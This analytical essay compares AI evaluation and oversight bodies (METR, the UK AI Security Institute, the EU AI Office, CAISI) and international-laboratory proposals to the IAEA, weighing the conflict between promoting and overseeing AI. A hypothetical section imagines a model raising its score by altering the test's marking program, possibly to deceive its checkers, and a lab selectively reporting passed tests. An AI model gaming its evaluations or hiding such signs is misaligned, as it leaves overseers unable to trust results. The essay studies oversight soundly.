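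The limits on scope resemble those of the IAEA's review of the water at Fukushima, where the reviewers competently answered the question Japan had asked. METR has more freedom at OpenAI than Apollo does. It will examine OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and it can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to check OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps. This could show whether the tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra also miss problems. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to consulting than oversight. According to a press report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and the firm declined.

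On 29 September both companies also made a political commitment by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Anthropic describes one clause as a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". The accord is voluntary, and the companies choose who examines them. OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord, so in practice each company agrees the terms of payment, access and publication with its evaluators. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. That fear is reasonable, but readers may need the same information to judge the risk.

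Anthropic compares METR's role to that of bank examiners, whom regulators place permanently inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison works well for access, because evaluators who work beside the engineers can learn how the technology is changing. The American consultants of 1946 thought inspectors could learn this only by building the technology themselves. The comparison is weaker on authority. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and their agency can order it to fix the problems they find, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

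### Britain's institute and the American block

The AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023, describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that does research "to enable advanced AI governance". The institute itself has no duty to promote AI, but the ministry does. In July 2025 the ministry signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered the use of AI in public services, investment in British infrastructure and closer cooperation with the institute. The same minister is therefore responsible for promotion and oversight, and the memorandum covers both.

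No case has become public of ministers softening one of the institute's findings. On 1 December the institute wrote in strong terms about OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network in just over five hours, without human help, although the test had taken five months to build. The institute called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Such strong language is weaker evidence of independence than it appears, because a finding that a model is very good at hacking also advertises the model's ability. Developers are less likely to welcome findings about a model's weaknesses. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in its tests before release.

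The institute's biggest weakness is that it cannot compel anyone to show it a model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving the institute access, although it had given access to similar American bodies. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time that had happened with an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. He also said the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

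On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models, and that this was policy "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

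The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the decision, according to Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that the institute would again test models before release. He partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The institute had already gone without Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks before the first report.

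The official reason for the block was security, which is a serious concern if a model can find weaknesses in government systems. British officials suspected protectionism. Either way, one government decided whether another government's inspectors could work, as happens when a state refuses entry to the IAEA. Unlike the IAEA, which can cite a treaty, AISI had only goodwill to rely on.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposed remedy for this weakness would give the institute something close to a dual mandate. They want it to help build a British AI-testing industry, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The institute's free testing software would become the standard tool, and its staff would help set the requirements that firms must meet to win government contracts. They acknowledge that this would go beyond the institute's current remit and need a deliberate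 political decision. The conflict would be milder than the IAEA's, since the institute would be promoting the firms that check AI rather than AI itself, and those firms gain when people worry about safety. But an institute that wanted British testing firms to succeed might find it awkward to report that one of them had missed something.

### The European and American offices

The European Commission's January 2024 decision creating the European AI Office gave the office both jobs. It must support the faster development and use of trustworthy AI that helps the European economy. It must also help enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and it supervises the developers of general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Different units do the two jobs, but they belong to the same Commission department.

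The office has legal powers that Britain's institute lacks. Under the AI Act the Commission can demand access to a model in order to evaluate it, and since August 2026 it can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are so new that the absence of a public clash between the office's two duties is very weak evidence that they are compatible. The closest thing to a clash came in November 2025, when the Commission proposed postponing many of the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, partly to reduce the burden on companies. That was an open political choice that needed the agreement of governments and the European Parliament, not a case of an official quietly dropping a finding.

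American policy can also limit EU regulators' access to AI models. Early in June 2026, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos, its most capable line of models. The EU lost that access days later, after an American export control order, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU's legal powers were little help while the American government was blocking its access.

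The American office states its promotional purpose most openly. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while making sure that commercial AI systems met national security standards. He also tasked it with protecting American technology from what he considered unnecessary foreign regulation. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, CAISI's mandate now focuses on national security.

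CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published in September 2025, involved both promotion and oversight. It found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance and security. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Lutnick presented the result as proof that American AI dominates. A gap that large is unlikely to come from bias alone, and the finding may be entirely right, but it also suited the centre's promotional duty. The IAEA has never had one country's industry to promote in this way, since its members include most of the countries that sell reactors.

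President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 again combined promotion with oversight. It promised that the best and most secure technology would be "deployed rapidly", and it told several agencies to set up a classified process to measure how well AI models can hack, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The results help decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads this order and a presidential memorandum four days later as a turn toward more caution, although the stated aim of both is faster adoption of AI.

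The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, is among the agencies that must design the tests. Anthropic engineers also reportedly help it use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House, even though the Department of War had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year. The NSA therefore has to measure an ability that it also uses. Its experience with the models probably makes it a better judge of what they can do. But an agency might be too strict in deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release if it wants to keep the best hacking tools to itself, or too lenient if it wants the developer to prosper. The tests are classified, so outsiders cannot check for either bias.

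## Proposals for a single international AI laboratory

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems also do most of the work of evaluating them. Some researchers want governments to replace these companies with one international laboratory, which would build such systems for everyone and be the only organization legally allowed to do so. If the laboratory also evaluated its own systems, its conflict of mandates would be worse than the IAEA's in most respects, because no one else could build comparable systems to judge them against. But it would have no rivals, and companies most often give the fear of falling behind a rival as their reason for moving fast. Most of the later plans separate the laboratory from its inspector, though few explain how the inspector would stay independent.

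### Who builds, who inspects and who decides

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) sets out the fullest plan for a single body. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. The consortium would be the only institution allowed to train models with more than a set amount of computing power. Member states would make cloud-computing firms refuse jobs above that limit, check that other members did the same, and restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that stayed out. The consortium would start with models about as capable as those of 2023, try to make them provably safe, and make them more capable only if it succeeded. Otherwise it would stop building and wait for new evidence. Its own staff would apparently decide whether it had succeeded. Hausenloy and colleagues also want someone to verify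 that the consortium's results are safe before release, but do not say who.

Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, had sketched a simpler version in the Financial Times that April. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) summarised his essay as a plea for companies to cooperate, concentrate on safety and accept some government oversight. Hogarth also imagined an "Island", a sealed and heavily guarded facility where experts would try to build AGI while the law banned all other attempts. Only systems that had been proved safe could leave it. He compared the facility to CERN, the European physics laboratory, but left open who would check the proof. (Two months later the British government chose him to chair the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute.)

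Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested three bodies: a research centre like CERN, where scientists would work together on the final steps towards AGI; an agency like the IAEA, which would watch for dangerous projects; and a council of many countries, which would decide how to use the results. As he describes it, the agency would mainly watch projects outside the centre, so it is unclear who would examine the centre's own systems for the council.

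Andrea Miotti, one of the consortium's three designers, runs the campaign group ControlAI, which published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. The plan is meant to stop anyone from developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, for 20 years. It includes a joint laboratory called GUARD, a separate commission to set and enforce limits, and a tribunal for disputes. Miotti's group went from proposing a single body to proposing several within a year. A reader of *A Narrow Path* on the forum LessWrong suggested that GUARD could win over industry by selling shares and subscriptions. But having investors and customers to please would bring back much of the commercial pressure that an international laboratory could avoid.

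The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* divides the work further. Under its proposal, only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk AI, and nobody could develop the most dangerous kinds until adequate safety measures existed. The convention could also create a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, and a way to settle disputes.

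Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions. National regulators would approve large training runs and decide whether companies could release the results. An International AI Agency would harmonise the national rules and inspect for compliance. Under a chip treaty modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries that complied could import the best chips. The United States, its allies and leading companies would build the most advanced systems together, in a project modelled more on the F-35 fighter programme than on CERN. Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable.

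Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website therefore does not provide for a laboratory. Instead, the treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency to track chips, check how their owners use them and restrict dangerous research. The agency's Executive Council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but no member would have a veto. A simple majority could order an inspection of a suspicious site.

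| Plan | Who builds | Who inspects | Who decides on release | Who can overrule | Building and judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational consortium (MAGIC) | Consortium | Consortium, for its own systems; states, for everyone else's | Consortium | Left open | Joined |
| Hogarth's Island | Experts in one facility | Left open | Left open; only systems proved safe may leave | Left open | Joined, unless somebody else checks the proof |
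| Hassabis's three bodies | Research centre | Separate agency | Council of many countries | The same council | Split |
| ControlAI's plan | GUARD | Commission | Commission, through its limits | Tribunal | Split, under one treaty |
| Framework convention | Joint laboratory | Standards agency | Left open | Council | Split |
| Belfield's four institutions | US-led partnership | National regulators and an international agency | National regulators | Left open | Split, but the agency also promotes AI |
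| Superintelligence agency | Nobody | Agency | Nobody | Executive Council | No builder |

Belfield's split is less complete than it looks. His international agency would have a dual mandate, in wording adapted from Article II of the IAEA Statute. It would promote frontier AI but not build it, so its conflict of interest would resemble the IAEA's. More seriously, the American government would lead the partnership, and American regulators would presumably decide whether to release what it built. The officials leading the partnership and the regulators would both answer to the president, as America's nuclear regulator and the department that promotes reactors increasingly do.

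### What leaders and scientists asked for in autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution to set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. This institution would inspect AI systems but not build them.

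Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Politico that he would prefer something like the IAEA inside the UN but wanted to keep other options open, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. The signatories did not call for slower research. Their text is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported.

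On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body to oversee the containment of AI systems that are good at hacking. The body would set standards for isolating such systems during testing and keep a register of serious incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The signatories also wanted independent oversight of the models. Again, the proposed body would oversee AI without running a laboratory. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has blamed the recent incidents on poor engineering.

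According to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged at a meeting in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. The pledge did not call for a body to build AI models or one to inspect them.

People who say they want an "IAEA for AI" therefore often mean only its inspections, but states may demand more. The Norwegian and Finnish signatories also want to avoid widening the gap in access to AI's benefits. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a study led by Chinese researchers with foreign experts, praises the IAEA for combining strict inspections with technical assistance. The treaty draft on the If Anyone Builds It website lets members contribute voluntarily to "beneficial uses of safe AI",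 much as IAEA members fund technical cooperation. In the 1950s, countries that expected help with nuclear technology insisted that the IAEA have a duty to promote it, and an AI inspectorate that needed nearly every country to join would probably face the same demand.

### The case for one body

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that testing a finished model comes too late, because a system's abilities may grow quickly during training. They think somebody must watch training constantly and be able to stop it, and that this requires a central laboratory with a monopoly. They are probably right that inspectors need to be present during training, but inspectors can be present without working for the builder. METR's staff already have broad access inside Anthropic while working for a separate organisation, and Belfield wants evaluators to test models during training as well as afterwards. Neither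 METR nor most regulators can yet order a company to stop training, but a treaty could give that power to an independent inspector as easily as to the laboratory's own safety team.

The argument that inspectors need to do research is harder to answer. The American consultants of 1946 thought that inspectors who did no research would fall behind the people they inspected, and AI methods change faster than reactor designs did. An independent inspectorate could train small models, without releasing them, to study how dangerous behaviour arises. But it would still learn about the newest methods later than the laboratory, and it would most need to understand them when methods changed suddenly.

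Few people know how to judge the most capable models, and splitting them between the laboratory and a separate inspectorate could leave both short of staff. But a treaty that closed every other frontier project would put many of the world's experts out of work, and the inspectorate could hire some of them if it paid nearly as well as the laboratory.

The best reason for a single laboratory is that it would end the race that led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause. A monopoly could pause for a year without losing customers to a competitor, which would matter more than almost any improvement in inspection. But a single laboratory with a separate inspector would be equally free from competition, so this is no reason to let the laboratory judge its own work.

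Miotti's *Taking control* (2023) blurs this distinction by presenting the consortium as a way "to enable democratic oversight of advanced AI". Member governments might well have more control over an international laboratory than over private companies. But control over a developer only helps safety if the governments can find out when something is going wrong, and under this plan they would find out mainly from the developer.

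### How promotion would act on a laboratory

The IAEA's promotion of nuclear energy distorts its oversight through budgets, workloads, the choice of questions, careers, members' goodwill and reputation. Some of these pressures would be weaker in an international AI laboratory that oversaw itself, but the most important ones would be stronger.

The laboratory would have only a few systems of its own to examine, whereas the IAEA has more material to inspect each time it succeeds in promoting nuclear power. The laboratory would still need somebody to look for illegal projects in the rest of the world, and that job would grow as chips became cheaper. Because it would own all the data about its models, it would not have to rely on a government for the facts, as the IAEA did after Chernobyl and Fukushima.

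Money would be a bigger problem. The same chips can test one model or train the next, so a director who extended testing would delay the laboratory's own research. The US Atomic Energy Commission faced a similar choice and took money from safety research. The laboratory's budget would also be far larger than the IAEA's. Belfield expected in 2024 that, if costs kept rising, the computing centre for a frontier model in 2030 would need a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Governments that borrowed that much would want results to show voters.

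The pressure to deliver benefits would grow too. Hausenloy and colleagues see a share in scientific breakthroughs and economic gains as a main reason for states to join their consortium. Other members lost no projects when the IAEA made its finding against Iran, but if the laboratory found its new system unsafe, every member would have to wait for the benefits. Even governments with no particular interest in AI companies would have a reason to hope that the system was found safe.

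Career concerns would matter more than in any nuclear agency. Scientists at the consortium would sign secrecy agreements, could be imprisoned for breaking them, and could not work on similar projects after leaving. These rules make sense as a way to keep dangerous methods from spreading. But an engineer who thought the director was ignoring a warning would have nowhere else to work in the field, and might risk prosecution by speaking publicly. The Atomic Energy Commission's dissenters could hardly have testified under such rules.

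The laboratory would also have more of its reputation at stake, because it would be judging systems its own staff had designed. A bad result could threaten its monopoly, since states would have given up their own projects on the understanding that the laboratory was the safe alternative. If it announced that it had nearly built something catastrophic, some states would question that decision. A serious accident would harm the laboratory far more than such an announcement, so it would have a strong reason to be careful. It would be least cautious where the danger was uncertain and could take years to appear.

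The biggest difference is that a single laboratory would have no others to compare it with. People could dispute the Chernobyl Forum's 4,000 deaths because epidemiologists elsewhere had much of the same data and had published higher estimates. Evaluators can currently run the same test on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a suspiciously good result from one company stands out. If only one laboratory built frontier systems, outsiders would have no other model to test and little experience with models of that power. Bias would be both more likely and harder to detect. Hausenloy and colleagues mention that the consortium could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific direction. They suggest this because different approaches would speed up safety research, but the laboratories could also check one another's results.

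### A warning sign one month before release

The laboratory might promise to deliver a system for designing medicines to its members on 1 June. On 1 May, its engineers might notice that the model, still in training, has raised its score on a test by altering the program that marks the answers. This may be a harmless result of a badly written test, or it may mean that the model has learned to deceive the people checking it, which would make its other test results unreliable.

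Some invented figures show how uncertain an honest judge would be. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 such models are dangerous, and that this warning sign appears in 90 per cent of dangerous models and 5 per cent of safe ones. It would then appear in 18 dangerous models and 49 safe ones, so the chance that this model is dangerous is

18 ÷ (18 + 49) = 27 per cent.

A second, independent test of equal accuracy would settle much of the doubt. If the warning appears again, the chance of danger rises to about 87 per cent. If it does not, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. The second test takes most of May.

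In a body that both develops and oversees AI, the engineers tell the head of training, who tells the director. The director can stop the run within the hour, since nobody has to negotiate and the people who best understand the model are in the building. A cautious director would handle this better than most outside inspectors could. But this director has promised the medicines to more than a hundred governments, and there are reasonable grounds to think the warning sign is harmless. The team could rewrite the test so that the model can no longer reach the marking program, which would make the sign disappear whether or not the cause had gone.

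The team could also run several new tests and rely on the one that came out well. A dangerous model passes each test only 10 per cent of the time, but if the laboratory tries five independent tests, the chance that it passes at least one is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 per cent.

If the director reports only that the model passed, the council will think the chance of danger is about 4 per cent, when it is actually about 13 per cent. This can happen without anyone lying about a result, because someone can find a plausible fault in each test the model failed. The council has no staff who can tell which tests mattered, and it learns of the warning, if at all, from the director's summary.

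In a split body, inspectors employed by another agency work in the laboratory and read the training records as they are produced. Under a rule agreed in advance, a sign of this kind suspends the run until the model passes a test the inspectors choose. The laboratory objects that the sign is trivial and that patients are waiting. The council can overrule the inspectors, but only by a recorded vote and with their reasons before it. The suspension probably delays the medicines by a few weeks.

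The split body can fail too. If the laboratory decides which records the inspectors see, as OpenAI does to some extent with its outside assessors, they may never learn about the sign. Inspectors who know less than the engineers may also stop the run over something that really is trivial. Like any safety agency, they would probably lean towards caution, and some of their mistakes would harm patients. And if the same council appoints both the director and the chief inspector, both will know if it badly wants the release.

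### What would make a joint laboratory safer

A separate inspectorate is the most important remedy. Its independence would depend on who appoints its head, since dividing the staff under the same leadership did not work at the Atomic Energy Commission. A treaty could let the countries that host or mainly finance the laboratory choose its director, and let the other countries choose the chief inspector. Technically advanced states, which have reserved seats on the IAEA's Board, would resist losing that kind of influence, though they might accept less influence over the inspectorate if they kept control of the laboratory.

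The inspectorate would need its own money and its own chips, because testing a frontier model takes large amounts of computing power. If it received a fixed share of the laboratory's spending, its budget would grow with its task. Five per cent of a laboratory that spent $20 billion a year would be $1 billion, more than the IAEA's whole budget. But the inspectors would then benefit financially whenever the laboratory expanded. Assessed dues, which the If Anyone Builds It draft uses for its agency's regular budget, avoid this problem, but governments could freeze them, as IAEA members have done.

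It is harder to give an inspectorate the power to publish in AI than in nuclear safety, because an inspector who described exactly how a model broke into a computer system might help others do the same. The inspectorate could still publish that it had stopped a run, when it did so, and any vote to overrule it. It could give the technical details to cleared experts from member states. METR's agreement with Anthropic shows that a compromise is possible. The laboratory's staff would need a legal right to take concerns to the inspectorate despite their secrecy agreements.

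Outside evaluators would be useful only if they stayed competent. METR's staff can judge frontier models partly because companies keep giving them access to new ones. Under a monopoly, an evaluator that the laboratory stopped inviting would soon lose its skills, so the treaty would have to guarantee access for several evaluators and let somebody other than the laboratory choose them. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* acknowledges at the end that an auditing body like the IAEA could complement the consortium. The plan is incomplete without such a body and should discuss it in more detail.

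All these remedies depend on the laboratory obeying an order to stop. Belfield describes a more direct method, in which chips start a large training run only after several parties have approved it with cryptographic keys. He proposes it to make stolen or diverted chips useless, but an inspector who held a key could also stop a run from starting, even if the director wanted it to go ahead. If every key holder had to agree, any of them could block a run for unrelated political reasons. Requiring three keys out of five would reduce this risk while still preventing the laboratory from acting alone. The system would help little if the warning came halfway through a run, unless the chips needed fresh approval at intervals.

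Others rely on the member states. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Belfield co-wrote, suggests that participants worried about safety could withhold funding. The threat is clumsy, since a state that withdraws probably also loses its share of the benefits, and the states most likely to worry may pay least. The paper also warns that centralised control could, in the worst case, let an oppressive government monopolise the technology, and finds it far from clear that existing proposals offer a satisfactory structure.

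*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes giving states much stronger powers. Most advanced computing power would be housed in a few secure facilities under an international organisation, and each state could monitor them independently. States could respond to danger in steps, from jointly switching off the facilities to, in extreme cases, intervening alone. Independent monitoring is good because it gives outsiders their own evidence. The right to intervene alone is dangerous, since a government that misread an ambiguous sign, like the one in the example, could attack a facility that was working safely.

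### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Many scholars think that AI and nuclear technology are too different for any of this to apply to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics point out that uranium is a physical substance while AI is software, that private companies lead AI research, and that AI changes faster than institutions can respond. They also note that no event has yet united governments about AI as Hiroshima did about the bomb, and that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules.

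Belfield answers three of these objections. He says evaluations will produce evidence that helps governments agree about the risks. A trained model is software, but training one takes enormous quantities of chips and electricity, which inspectors can count. He also says most assessments find the IAEA remarkably successful. The reply about chips is the strongest, but it holds only while the best models need huge computing centres. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ calculations for any training run outside the consortium. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 had used about 20 times as much, so inspectors could easily have spotted a run of that size. The limit would have to fall as methods improved, and at some point inspectors would be looking for training runs in ordinary computer rooms. His reply about agreement has held up less well, because governments had far more evidence by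 autumn 2026 and the leading AI powers still did not sign the Norwegian and Finnish text.

These objections mostly concern whether an international body could police everyone else. They count against a single laboratory at least as much as against an inspectorate, because a monopoly fails if others can secretly break it. They have little bearing on whether a developer can fairly judge its own work. The evidence that self-judgment is a problem comes from American reactors, Japanese regulators and offshore drilling, and it does not depend on AI resembling uranium.

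Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, for instance as a warning about what will fail. One reviewed work concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Belfield's allied partnership, combined with a treaty that controls other countries' access to chips, invites the same reaction from China. A multinational consortium would look fairer, but it would require the United States and China to trust each other with a technology that both consider vital to their security.

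Two other differences suggest that the nuclear cases understate the danger of letting a laboratory judge itself. Radiation has an agreed unit of dose, so anyone with the collective dose from Chernobyl can calculate a projected death toll and challenge the official one. No comparable unit exists for how dangerous an AI model is, which makes it easier for a laboratory to reach the favourable answer it hopes for. Mistakes in AI may also be impossible to correct, because if a laboratory wrongly clears a model and copies of it escape, a later and more honest assessment cannot bring them back. After Chernobyl, the WHO published a fuller estimate of the deaths within months, and doctors could still treat most of the children whose thyroid cancers the IAEA's experts had missed.
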